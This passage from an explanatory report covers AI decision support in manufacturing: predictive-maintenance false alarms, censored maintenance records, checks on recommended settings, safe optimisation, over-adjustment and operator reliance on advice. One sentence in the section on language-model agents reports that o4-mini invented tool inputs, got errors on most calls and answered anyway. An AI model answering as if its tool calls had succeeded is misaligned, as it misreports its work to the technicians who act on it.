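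A manager sees a saving of $2.43 million in these totals, but the technicians get 11 or 12 alarms a week and find nothing wrong about five times in six. They may reasonably conclude that the system doesn't work. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) cites studies in which frequent false alarms made people trust an alarm system less, respond more slowly and ignore more of its alarms. But the evidence is mixed. In a driving experiment, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warnings. Neither source covers maintenance technicians.

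The plant should tell technicians before they start that about one alarm in six will be true, and that the checks pay for themselves because a failure costs 20 times as much as a maintenance job. Technicians also need to know that even if the model works exactly as expected, any ten alarms in a row have a 19% chance of all being false. For twenty in a row, the chance is only 3.5%, so a run that long is a good reason to ask an engineer to check the model. Each order should state the estimated risk and what to look for, since "bearing vibration has doubled since Monday" is more useful than a red light.

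Changing the task that an alarm triggers can save more than changing the alarm threshold. If a technician first inspects the machine for $200 and does the $2,000 job only after finding a fault, the total cost falls from $1.57 million to about $700,000. This assumes that inspection finds every fault, but inspecting first would remain cheaper until inspections missed about a quarter of them. Raising the threshold also reduces wasted visits, but it leads to more missed failures. *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025), which tested a failure predictor on a naval system and a machine tool, found the results quite sensitive to the threshold.

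Small trials can't measure the false-alarm rate precisely. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports one false alarm in 20 tests of a language-model agent and calls this 5% rate significantly better than existing systems. With so few tests, the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%. Even if it were 5%, technicians would still face the workload in the example above.

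### What nobody sees after a replacement

In a laboratory task with 80 students, Wiczorek and Meyer found that telling participants after each decision whether they had been right made them rely more on an accurate alarm system. A maintenance department can't always provide this feedback. If a technician replaces a bearing after an alarm and the machine keeps running, the department may not know whether the replacement prevented a failure or the old bearing would have lasted another year.

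Statisticians call such a record censored because it shows that the part lasted until its removal, but not when it would have failed. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) notes that most maintenance datasets are heavily censored and contain few examples of parts that ran to failure. Developers have to decide how to count censored records when they score a model. *A two-level machine learning framework for predictive maintenance* (2022) counts any alarm on a preventively replaced machine as false, which penalises the model for alarms that may have been correct.

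Retraining can make the problem worse. If the plant in the example answers every alarm and prevents all 90 failures, its records will show 585 alarms followed by no failures, and ten failures in weeks without an alarm. A new model trained on these records could learn that the warning signs are safe. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes this effect in general terms and suggests, among other remedies, keeping a hold-out set of cases in which nobody acts on the predictions. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, find a related problem in decisions about people, where retraining only on cases with visible outcomes can mislead the model.

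Some statistical methods can use censored records. Ganesaraman and Kulkarni (2026), in *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling*, estimate how long parts last when a plant replaces all of them at fixed intervals and replaces any that fail in between. A part removed in working order after 300 hours counts as having lasted at least 300 hours. This works because the plant removes working parts on a schedule, regardless of how worn they look. If it instead removes parts in response to an alarm, it takes out the ones that look worst, and those left in place are no longer a representative sample.

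Inspecting the removed parts recovers some of the missing evidence. A technician can measure the wear on a tool or cut open a bearing, then record whether a fault had begun. Airlines did this to decide how long engine parts could stay in service. Nowlan and Heap report that for one engine used on the DC-10, the regulator required two sets of parts to be inspected before it would raise the initial limit of 1,500 hours. The airline could use parts from engines that had come in for other repairs, so it didn't have to remove engines just to inspect them.

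Inspectors can also be too pessimistic. Nowlan and Heap describe many cases in which highly qualified teams judged parts too worn to survive to a higher age limit. When the airline let such parts stay in service with no limit, their failure rates did not rise. A measurement of wear is therefore better evidence than an opinion about how long the part would have lasted, and leaving some parts in service provides better evidence than either.

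A plant can test the model's low risk estimates by delaying some maintenance orders. Suppose it services certain machines on a fixed calendar, and the model estimates that each has a 1% risk of failing in the following week. The plant delays 100 of these orders by a week, choosing them at random so that nobody picks the healthiest machines. If the estimate is right, the plant should expect one failure, at an extra cost of about $38,000. If at most one machine fails, the plant has good evidence that the risk is below the 5% threshold, because a true risk of 5% would produce so few failures less than 4% of the time. It can then service these machines less often.

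Reliabilityweb reports a similar result from US Navy submarines, where most of the components that showed no sign of wearing out had once been overhauled twice as often. Another advantage of longer intervals, Ganesaraman and Kulkarni point out, is that the records also show what every shorter interval would have cost. The method is unsuitable where a failure could hurt someone. It also provides little information about high-risk alarms, because they are too expensive to ignore on purpose. At a risk of 15%, 100 delays would cost about $570,000.

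### When a language-model agent reads the monitor

A technician may soon ask a language-model agent which tool needs attention instead of reading the monitoring system directly, but the agent can introduce errors of its own. Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested such agents in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, a study from the University of Michigan and General Motors. The study used ultrasonic metal welding, which joins parts of battery packs by vibrating them under pressure. An existing model classified the welding tool as new, worn or damaged from sensor signals. The agents had to query this model and answer questions about a batch of welds, such as which weld had the highest probability of a worn tool.

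Ajenifujah and colleagues gave six language models six batch tasks, three times each. They counted an answer as correct if it matched what a short script computed from the same monitoring model. They also reworded three of the tasks in 27 ways.

| Language model | Six batch tasks | Reworded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 of 18 | 80 of 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 80 of 81 |
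| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 of 18 | 72 of 81 |
| o4-mini | 17 of 18 | 69 of 81 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 of 18 | 58 of 81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 of 18 | 44 of 81 |

Scores on the six tasks ranged from 39% to 100%. All of the Claude models' errors on the reworded tasks came from one question in which several welds were nearly tied.

Ajenifujah and colleagues then repeated four of the tasks and traced every step of the 15 failures. The values returned by the monitoring model matched the script's each time. In ten cases the agent never obtained the value it needed to answer, and in four it had the value but chose the wrong weld. In the remaining case, o4-mini invented inputs for a tool that takes none, received error messages for seven of its eight calls and answered anyway. The two GPT-4.1 models accounted for 13 of the failures.

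The most common mistake occurred because the software kept only the most recently loaded weld in memory. The GPT-4.1 models often loaded all eight welds at once, read the values for the last one and then named the first weld on the list. When Ajenifujah and colleagues allowed only one tool call at a time, GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 25 to 60 out of 60. A plant that sees such errors should check the connection between the agent and its tools before replacing the language model.

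The tests ran in July 2026, and stronger models than any of the six now exist. The study covers a single welding process, and its scores measure agreement with the monitoring model, which was right about the tool's condition 92% of the time. For fixed questions, the script gives the exact answer at almost no cost, so an agent is worth using mainly for questions that have no script. Ajenifujah and colleagues recommend logging every tool call with the value it returned. Without that log, a technician sent to the wrong tool would find nothing wrong and record another false alarm, even though the monitor's prediction was correct.

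## Checking whether a recommended change is feasible and worth making

Suppose a system recommends lowering the holding pressure on the 50.03 mm moulded part from 420 to 390 bar. Its model estimates that each bar changes the length by 0.001 mm, so the change should bring the average back to 50.00 mm. The plant can run a series of checks before anyone acts on this recommendation. It makes sense to start with simple lookups, which take almost no effort and can rule out many bad recommendations.

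### The checks in order

| Check | What software can do | What needs someone who knows the line |
|---|---|---|
| Can the plant set this parameter? | Look it up in a list of settings | Work out which setting would change a quantity that the plant only measures |
| Is the value within machine and safety limits? | Compare it with stored limits | Notice that a worn or repaired machine no longer matches them |
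| Is it in the approved window? | Compare it with the window for this product | Decide whether a value outside the window is worth an approval request |
| Is the combination close to past data? | Calculate a distance | Recognise conditions today that nobody recorded |
| Does it harm another characteristic, cycle time or tool life? | Predict the effects for which it has a model | Think of effects that nobody measures |
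| Can the plant make the change now, and undo it? | Check the schedule and store the old settings | Know what else is changing on the line |
| Does the process need adjusting at all? | Separate lasting changes from chance variation | Find the cause of a lasting change |

A recommendation to reduce peak cavity pressure, for example, would fail at the first row.

Machine limits describe what the equipment can do, while safety limits protect people and the mould. The approved window is usually narrower than either. It applies to one product made in a particular way, so software that stores a single window for each machine may allow a value that nobody has approved for the part now running. A setting outside the window may still be good, but the plant needs approval before using it.

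Side effects are harder to check. Lower holding pressure can leave dents in the surface of a part, and a system that predicts only length won't detect them. A change can also work as intended but cost more than it saves. Centring the moulded part prevents about 1,170 bad parts in a million. If the plant makes a million parts a year and each scrapped part costs $2, this saves $2,340 a year. A longer cooling time that achieved the same correction but added half a second to every cycle would take an extra 139 machine hours a year, costing about $8,300 at $60 an hour. The longer cycle might still be worthwhile if the bad parts would otherwise reach a customer, where each one costs far more than $2.

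The operator should also check how quickly a change takes effect and whether it can be reversed. A new holding pressure takes effect on the next cycle, and the operator can restore the old one just as quickly. Mould temperature takes longer to settle, so someone has to set aside the parts made in the meantime. Some actions, such as spraying an extra layer of phosphor on an LED panel, cannot be reversed. Even a reversible change should wait if the operator has just loaded a new batch of resin, because it would be hard to tell which of the two had affected part length.

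### How far a setting is from past data

Checking each setting separately is not enough to show whether a recommendation lies where the model has little data to go on.

In the plant's records, holding pressure averages 420 bar with a standard deviation of 20, and mould temperature averages 60°C with a standard deviation of 4. The plastic shrinks more in a hot mould, so operators raise the pressure to compensate, and pressure and temperature therefore have a correlation of 0.9. The system now recommends 390 bar while the mould is at 66°C. Each value is 1.5 standard deviations from its average, which is ordinary on its own, but the plant has never used such a low pressure with such a hot mould.

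The Mahalanobis distance takes this correlation into account. For a set of values x, it is

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where μ contains the past averages and Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how much the values vary and how they vary together. With two parameters, the formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations from the averages and ρ is the correlation. For 390 bar at 66°C, D² is (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19, or 45, so D is 6.7. For 390 bar at 54°C, the middle term becomes negative and D is only 1.5. If the past data are normally distributed, 97.5% of pairs have a distance below 2.7. The plant could use this as a cutoff, which would reject the hot mould and accept the cool one.

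*Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of cement substitutes made from slag, applied the same 97.5% rule to 15 inputs. The rule removed 85,025 of 139,680 candidate mixes (61%), even though each individual value was within the range of the data.

A small distance doesn't guarantee a good prediction. The slag study treats its cutoff as a rule of thumb, partly because its data combine different types of mixture. If a plant makes two products at very different settings, a setting halfway between them is close to the overall average, so its distance is small even if the plant has never used it. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) similarly warns that when the distance is used to screen a model's simulated accidents, an incorrect simulation can still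 be close to the training data. The check also doesn't detect confounding. In the example of damp and dry resin, the plant had often used both pressures, so the harmful advice to switch every batch to low pressure would have passed.

*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2024) compares other ways of keeping a search near its data. The simplest, a box, allows any value between the lowest and highest on record for each setting, so it would allow 390 bar at 66°C. The convex hull allows only weighted averages of past settings, which would normally exclude that pair. The hull can be too strict with a hundred or more inputs, because new cases then almost never fall inside it.

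Zhu and Burer's own method adds the results of past runs to the hull. Some weighted average of past runs must then match both the recommended settings and the predicted result. If the lowest scrap rate on record is 2%, the search can't choose a setting for which the model predicts 1%. This limits the search's tendency to pick settings where the model's predictions are too optimistic. On test problems with known answers, predictions at the chosen settings were generally closer to the truth than with the other methods. But the search would also exclude a real improvement beyond anything on record.

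*Intelligent Decision Support System for Updating Control Plans* (Oukhay, Zaraté and Ben Romdhane, 2020) describes a system for a maker of airbag wiring that recommends how to inspect a product, based on the most similar past case. Similarity depends on Cp, Cpk and the rates of defects found inside and outside the plant. If no past case is close enough, a person chooses the inspection method. Otherwise, a person must confirm the recommendation, and after a set period the plant compares the results with its targets. If an automatic recommendation misses them, the plant changes the similarity threshold. The system adds up the four differences without scaling them, so the distance depends on whether someone enters defect rates as fractions or percentages. The Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem.

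### Constraints in the search or a filter afterwards

A plant can build its limits into the search as constraints, or apply them afterward with a filter that discards any recommendation that breaks them. A filter is easy to add to an existing system and to inspect. But if the search returns only one recommendation and the filter rejects it, the operator gets no advice.

Moving a rejected value to the nearest limit can make things worse. Suppose the search recommends 360 bar with a shorter cooling time, but the lowest approved pressure is 380 bar. Raising the pressure to 380 bar keeps a cooling time that was chosen for 360. If the search includes the limit from the start, it can look for the best cooling time at 380 bar or find a better combination elsewhere in the approved window.

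Constraints can also describe how inputs depend on one another. Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, let experts specify these links or estimate them from data. Their search then avoids changing one input without adjusting a linked one, and avoids combinations that an expert has ruled out. Their practical test was in email marketing, but moulding also has linked inputs.

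Built-in constraints are not always strict. Bobek and colleagues' search penalises violations but doesn't forbid them. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) describes a search that learns a constraint from data and stays in a region around the data it has used. If no setting in that region satisfies the learned constraint, the search allows a violation at a penalty, so it can return a setting that its own model predicts will be unacceptable. A plant using either method still needs a final filter to remove settings that violate the constraints.

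*Integrating Factual and Normative Industrial Knowledge via Constraint-Aware Graph Attention* (Chen, Li and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that recommends machining plans for aerospace parts. A plan specifies the operations, their order, the equipment and the parameters. The data came from one company and covered 115 parts and 507 plans. Two engineers, each with more than 15 years' experience, scored 270 rules from −1 (prohibited) to +1 (strongly recommended). The rules covered which operations suit a material, a required precision or a shape, and which operation must come first. One rule discourages high-speed milling of cast iron without coolant.

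The system uses these scores as it learns which plans suit which parts. Another component, called a gate, learns how strongly to apply each rule in a given case. Chen and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the company's actual choice for each part appeared at the top of the list.

| Version of the system | Score for the top recommendation |
|---|---|
| Rules with the gate | 0.909 |
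| No rules | 0.790 |
| Rules without the gate | 0.776 |

Using the rules without the gate gave slightly worse results than using no rules. Chen and colleagues explain that a rule such as "high-precision surfaces require grinding" is generally right but can suppress a valid alternative, such as turning hardened steel on a lathe. The rules helped most when there were few records. With all the training data, a simple search for similar parts scored 0.900, almost as high as the full system. With 40% of the data, the search scored 0.348, while the full system scored 0.591.

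Chen and colleagues argue that filtering a model's output afterwards is worse because it can't correct what the model has already learned. Their experiment doesn't settle this, since the version without rules had no filter either. The score measures agreement with the company's past choices, and nobody machined parts to compare the plans. The system is a prototype that process engineers have not yet tested in production.

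All of the full system's recommendations satisfied the rules, but Chen and colleagues give no comparable figure for the version without the rules. Because the gate can reduce a rule's influence almost to zero, future recommendations are not guaranteed to comply. This flexibility is useful for a preference between grinding and turning, but a pressure that could burst a hose needs a fixed limit, which a separate program can check in one line of code.

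### Searching outward from a known good setting

The plant may have to try new settings to find out whether they are acceptable. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), known constraints are easy to handle because a program can check them before a trial. Constraints that only a trial can reveal, such as the pressure at which parts become too weak, are harder to handle.

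Bayesian optimisation chooses trials when each one is expensive. It fits a model to the results so far, estimates how uncertain the model is at every setting, and uses both to choose the next trial. *Self-Optimizing Grinding Machines using Gaussian Process Models and Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) applied it to the cost of grinding, with separate models for surface roughness and temperature. *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (2025) points out that such methods aim to finish at an acceptable setting but may try unacceptable ones along the way. A plant can accept that if it discards the trial parts, but not if a trial could damage an aircraft fuselage.

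Safe Bayesian optimisation tries to keep every trial acceptable. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known method, SafeOpt. SafeOpt starts from at least one setting known to be safe. After each trial, it works out which other settings are almost certainly safe. From these, it selects those that might be the best or might reveal more safe settings, and tries the one with the most uncertain result.

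A plant can decide which settings are safe to try by using a limit on how quickly the result can change. Suppose a part's average breaking force must be at least 50 newtons. At the current setting of 420 bar, the plant measures 60, with an error of no more than 2, so the true average is at least 58. If an engineer is sure that the force changes by at most 0.2 newtons per bar, it can't fall below 50 within 40 bar of that setting. The plant can therefore try 380 bar. If it measures 57 there, the true average is at least 55, and the plant can go a further 25 bar, to 355. The steps get shorter as the force approaches the minimum.

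This safety depends on the figure of 0.2. If the force instead falls by 0.5 newtons per bar, the first step could take it from 60 to 40 newtons. Fiedler and colleagues found a related problem in practical versions of SafeOpt. The theory requires a bound on the model's error that is very hard to derive, and as far as they know, every implementation had replaced it with a rule of thumb that invalidates the guarantee. They propose a method that needs only the limit on the rate of change and a bound on the measurement error, though someone who knows the process still has to supply both.

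A safe search can also miss the best setting. If good settings exist at 420 and 300 bar but parts made at 350 are too weak, a search that starts at 420 will never reach 300. The method assumes that a setting gives the same average result each time, so a setting that was safe with last month's resin may not be safe now. The current production setting is a natural place to start, and the search should stay inside the approved window unless the plant has permission to leave it.

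### Why correcting every deviation makes a stable process worse

A feasible change may still be unnecessary. The statistician W. Edwards Deming illustrated this by dropping marbles through a funnel aimed at a target. The marbles land around the target at random, and someone moves the funnel after each drop to compensate for the last miss. The Deming Institute describes such changes, made without studying the causes of the variation, as tampering. Olsen (2007) reports in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* that Deming credited the demonstration to Lloyd Nelson.

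The mathematics is short. Suppose the moulding process is centred on its target and only chance affects each part. Let eₜ be the chance deviation of part t, with variance σ², and let aₜ be the total effect of all adjustments so far. The part's deviation from the target is

yₜ = aₜ + eₜ

If the operator corrects the full deviation after every part, the next adjustment is

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ − yₜ = −eₜ

and the next part's deviation is

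yₜ₊₁ = eₜ₊₁ − eₜ

Each part now has its own chance error plus the reverse of the previous part's. The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ².

For the moulded part, the standard deviation rises by a factor of √2, from 0.040 to 0.057 mm, and Cp falls from 1.25 to 0.88. Parts outside the specification rise from about 180 to about 8,000 per million. This could happen even if each of these corrections is small, reversible and inside the approved window.

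Another of Deming's rules is to move the funnel to wherever the last marble landed. Olsen compares this to a worker who matches the colour of each batch to the one before, without looking at the original target. The errors then accumulate. If a worker matched each moulded part to the previous one, the 25th part would have a standard deviation of 0.20 mm, five times that of the first.

Full correction gives successive measured deviations a correlation of −0.5, so a short part tends to follow a long one. An engineer who sees this pattern should find out whether a person or a program is adjusting the machine too often.

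Correcting a lasting error is still consistent with the funnel experiment. If 25 parts average 50.03 mm, chance alone would explain an error in that average of only about 0.008 mm (0.040 divided by √25). The process is almost certainly off centre, so a single correction of 0.03 mm is justified, though it would not be if only one part had been measured at 50.03 mm.

### When the process drifts

Deming's result applies to a process whose average stays the same. In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, Macgregor (1990) objects that the average often changes in continuous process industries such as chemicals, where active control has worked very well for decades. If a mould gradually warms or a tool wears, today's deviation helps predict tomorrow's, and leaving the process alone lets the error grow.

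Del Castillo and Göb (2019), in *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy*, use a standard model of drift in which part of each chance disturbance disappears and the rest stays in the process. If a fraction λ stays, the best forecast of the next disturbance is an exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA:

new forecast = λ × latest disturbance + (1 − λ) × old forecast

The disturbance is the deviation the part would have had without any adjustments. With λ = 0.2, the latest disturbance has a weight of 20% in the forecast, the one before it 16%, and so on. Correcting for this forecast after every part amounts to correcting 20% of the latest deviation. If a part is 0.05 mm too long, the operator lowers the pressure by 10 bar instead of the 50 bar needed for a full correction.

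The table compares the two policies with making no correction. It gives the standard deviation of the length, in millimetres, at the 101st measurement. In the drifting process, 20% of each disturbance stays.

| Share of each deviation corrected | Stable process | Drifting process |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.089 |
| 20% | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| All | 0.057 | 0.051 |

If the process turns out to be stable, a partial correction raises the variance only slightly, to 2σ² / (2 − λ), which is 11% above σ² when λ is 0.2. On the drifting process, the partial correction removes all of the predictable error. Full correction is too strong even there, because most of each deviation would have disappeared by itself.

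Semiconductor plants use EWMA controllers of this kind to set the recipe for the next production run. To convert a deviation into a change of setting, the controller needs an estimate of the setting's effect. If holding pressure changes the length by 0.002 mm per bar, twice the model's estimate, a correction meant to remove 20% of the deviation removes 40%, which is tolerable. But a correction meant to remove the whole deviation changes the length by twice as much as it should, so parts that were 0.05 mm too long become 0.05 mm too short, and the next correction makes them too long again. Late measurements also cause trouble, and *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (2015) treats them as a separate problem. Unless the controller allows for the delay, it may correct the same error several times before it receives the result of the first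 correction.

### Dead bands

Correcting after every measurement is impractical if each adjustment takes an operator's time or stops the machine. With a dead band, the operator leaves the process alone while the forecast stays within a set distance of the target. When the forecast leaves the band, the operator corrects the whole forecast deviation in one adjustment.

For the drifting process above, the plant might choose a band of ±0.024 mm. The operator does nothing if the forecast is 0.015 mm too long, but lowers the pressure by 26 bar if it reaches 0.026 mm. On average, the operator makes an adjustment after about 13 measurements, and the standard deviation rises only from 0.040 to about 0.041 mm. A system in advisory mode would therefore make far fewer recommendations while keeping almost the same quality.

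The best width for a dead band, the range of deviations left uncorrected, depends on costs. Del Castillo and Göb add the cost of being off target, which grows with the square of the deviation, to a fixed cost for each adjustment, and look for the width that minimises the total. Expensive adjustments justify a wide band. Control limits, by contrast, are set without considering these costs. Del Castillo and Göb also cite a finding that some dead band is worthwhile even when adjustments are free, if the operator can't set the machine exactly.

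Their article extends the method to two characteristics, such as length and weight. They divide each forecast deviation by the typical size of its changes from one measurement to the next, add the absolute values of the two results, and adjust the process when the sum exceeds a limit. With a limit of 3, scaled deviations of 1.8 for length and 1.5 for weight would trigger an adjustment, although neither would do so alone.

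A stricter approach is to adjust the process only after a statistical signal that it has changed. *The Funnel Experiment* (Singer and Ben-Gal, 2007) attributes this approach to Box and Kramer. Whichever rule the plant chooses, regular adjustments can make its control charts misleading. Singer and Ben-Gal simulated a process with a rule that corrected for the average of the last two deviations. One chart gave false alarms for 40% of its points instead of the intended 5%, even after they had adjusted the chart for the relationship between successive measurements. Two other kinds of chart gave no alarm when the process changed.

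Successful correction can also hide a fault. If a cooling channel slowly becomes blocked, a controller may keep part length on target by gradually changing the holding pressure, and a chart of the length will show nothing unusual. The plant should chart the pressure setting too. Software can report that the setting has moved 40 bar in the same direction since Monday, but someone has to inspect the mould to find the cause.

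## Whether operators follow the recommendations

A recommendation improves the process only if someone carries it out. In advisory mode, that person is usually the operator, who can refuse it or do nothing.

Trusting a system is different from relying on it. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, uses Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is what the person then does. An operator may trust a system but ignore its recommendation because the line is behind schedule, or distrust it but follow the recommendation because a supervisor insists. A questionnaire can measure trust, but to measure reliance the plant has to record what operators did with each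 recommendation.

Neither of two recent studies shows how often experienced production-line operators follow AI recommendations. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) surveyed maritime professionals about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. Their trust was stable across scenarios, though they worried about over-reliance and loss of expertise. The survey recorded what they thought of the assistant, so it doesn't show whether they would follow it. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) observed behaviour in a simulated formaldehyde plant, where one of four groups of 23 people had AI support. Most of the participants were chemical engineering students, and their average age was 25.

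### Knowledge the model lacks

People sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, trace the term to a 2015 article by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In many cases, though, operators refuse a recommendation simply because they have information missing from the model's data, such as that a colleague has just loaded a new batch of resin.

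Warehouse packers at the Chinese company Alibaba received instructions from an algorithm on which items to put in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that the departures made packing slower. Some were information deviations, in which the packer had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. Others were complexity deviations, in which the packer could not or did not want to follow the instruction exactly.

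Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict when a packer would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance instead of trying to enforce the original ones. In a field experiment that randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm, the new one reduced switching from 29.5% to 23.8% of the targeted packages and cut their average packing time by 4.5%.

The distinction also applies to a production line. If an operator refuses a lower holding pressure because the resin has changed, the system needs data on resin batches. If the operator makes only one of three linked changes because the other two are fiddly, the system needs to give simpler advice. The percentages may not apply, because a packer sees at once whether the items fit, while a moulding operator may wait hours for a measurement.

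### Extra work, false alarms and output targets

Kawaguchi, in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, ran a field experiment with a company that operates drinks machines around Tokyo. Each week, an algorithm recommended which drinks to stock in each machine, then learned from the sales. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), simulations had suggested that the algorithm would raise revenue, but in the field it did not, because on average the workers did not follow its advice.

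The workers had an incentive to increase sales, but they gave the extra work as their main reason for refusing the advice. High performers were more likely to ignore it. Kawaguchi also had workers forecast the sales of new products and used their forecasts as the algorithm's starting point. HKUST reports that this made workers slightly more willing to follow the advice, and that high performers were then more likely than others to follow it. The comparisons between types of worker are weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because Kawaguchi did not randomly assign workers to those types.

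On a production line, some recommendations take more work to follow than others. If a new mould temperature takes 20 minutes to settle and the machine makes a part every 30 seconds, the operator has to set aside 40 parts. If all 40 become scrap and the new temperature then lowers the scrap rate by one percentage point, the operator recovers only about nine parts in the rest of an eight-hour shift, and the plant breaks even during the fifth shift. An operator whose target is good parts per shift therefore has a reason to leave the change to somebody else.

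False alarms add work too. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes predictive maintenance at a German car maker, where every warning required an inspection at the machine. Operators coped by collecting warnings and deciding which were urgent. Someone looking only at the records might mistake a postponed inspection for a refusal to inspect.

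### Pride, experience and blame

The best-documented factory case is the Tata Steel works at IJmuiden in the Netherlands. Partnership on AI's *Tata Steel Europe* draws on interviews from 2018, when the plant had put about 15 analytical models into use. One helped choose raw materials for coke, and another warned operators that a process might become unstable. Data scientists found that operators were often reluctant at first, trusted the old way of working more than a model nobody could fully explain, and took pride in expertise built up over years. Managers said operators began to trust a model after seeing it work, for example when it warned of a breakdown.

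The interviewers spoke to executives, plant managers, project managers and data scientists, but not to operators. "Pride" is therefore the managers' explanation, and an operator might have described the same refusal as caution. The study also didn't measure how many recommendations people followed. Management credited the programme with raising operating profit (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) by about 13% in its first year, but this figure covers all the models together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the operators' cooperation.

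Allen and Choudhury tested the role of experience more directly, among IT support staff at a large Indian technology company. For each help request, a new tool suggested solutions from a library of about 7,000 sets of instructions. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, though nobody told the staff this. In four-hour sessions, 154 volunteers resolved some requests by hand and some with the tool. Most received the same four problems both ways, with only details such as the user's name changed.

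Overall, the staff resolved about the same share of requests with the tool as without it. But those with moderate experience did significantly better with it, the most experienced did about the same, and the least experienced did worse. The least and most experienced staff often set aside requests for which the tool had the right answer. The least experienced tended to set aside harder requests, which typically took nine minutes longer to resolve than the ones they attempted. The most experienced set aside requests that were no harder than the rest.

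In interviews, senior staff said they could not tell from a short label whether a solution would disturb connected systems, and that they would be held responsible if it did. One said, "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook." This explanation is less certain than the main result because it rests on interviews and exploratory comparisons. Among the requests attempted with the tool, more experienced staff tended to succeed more often, although they were the most reluctant to use its advice.

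A senior moulding operator may have similar worries about how a lower pressure will affect a part's surface. But operators would use a system for months, not four hours, so they would have more opportunity to learn when it is right.

An operator who expects to be blamed for losses may have good reason to refuse a change that would benefit the plant. Suppose a recommended change has a 90% chance of saving $500 and a 10% chance of costing $1,000, for an average gain of $350. If a manager asks about every loss that follows a change but never notices a saving, the operator gains nothing by accepting. Even an operator who gets full credit for savings will refuse if a dollar lost through their own change counts more than 4.5 times as much as a dollar saved. Scrap from an unchanged setting usually counts as normal process performance, so nobody asks who decided to leave the setting alone.

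Some people also worry about appearing to depend on AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes a field experiment on an online labour platform that made some workers' reliance on AI recommendations visible to others. These workers relied on the AI less, and the drop was as large as if workers in the unobserved group had rejected 14% of the recommendations they accepted.

### How operators switched off advanced process control

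Refineries and chemical plants have faced this problem for decades. Their advanced process control is usually multivariable predictive control, in which a computer uses a model of the plant to adjust several flows, temperatures and pressures together, often every minute. The aim is to keep the plant near its most profitable limits. The control is closed-loop, but operators can switch it off and can usually narrow the range allowed for each setting.

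Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, an older trade article, cites a survey by Shell in which such controllers were running 86% of the time and a study of ethylene plants that put the figure at 77%. But it also reports that they commonly deliver only half their original value within three years. Without adequate support, according to the article, 25% fail within months and another 40% within about three years. These figures are rough, and the article leads up to a case study of a maintenance product, but they show that a controller can be running without being much use.

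In *Switching off*, Boder, a control engineer with 39 years' experience, describes being called to a refinery where the optimiser had been off for a long time. The operators had gradually tightened the limits on nearly every flow, temperature and pressure until the system had no room to improve anything. If operators narrow the ranges of two settings to a tenth of their original width each, only 1% of the original combinations remain, even if the controller is on all day.

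Boder gives both technical and work-related reasons for switching a controller off. The process may have changed since engineers built the model, or the model may lack a limit that operators consider important. An operator may also have missed the training, find that the controller doesn't make the job easier, or prefer to run the plant by hand. Large controllers are more likely to be disabled because operators tend to switch off the whole system when one part performs badly. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013) adds that operators sometimes return to old habits within months, and that people sometimes blame the controller unfairly after an incident.

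Some plants lock most of the limits, so operators can change only the essential ones or switch the controller off. Boder notes that this stops operators from quietly tightening the limits and forces engineers to deal with the problem when someone switches the controller off. But it also gives good operators less scope to think about how to run the plant, and few sites do it.

Advisory systems probably fare worse than this history suggests, because an operator must act to stop a controller, whereas a recommendation has no effect if the operator does nothing.

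### Why acceptance rate is a poor target

If managers respond to refusals by setting a target for the acceptance rate, they could end up favouring worse advice, as an experiment with a virtual kitchen shows. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri describe a game in which players assign cooking tasks to three virtual workers and then lose the fastest one, the chef. In an earlier study, Bastani and others gave 1,011 players either no tip or one of three tips. An algorithm had produced one tip, that the server should cook twice, which seemed wrong because the server cooks slowly. Previous players had suggested another, that the server should cook once.

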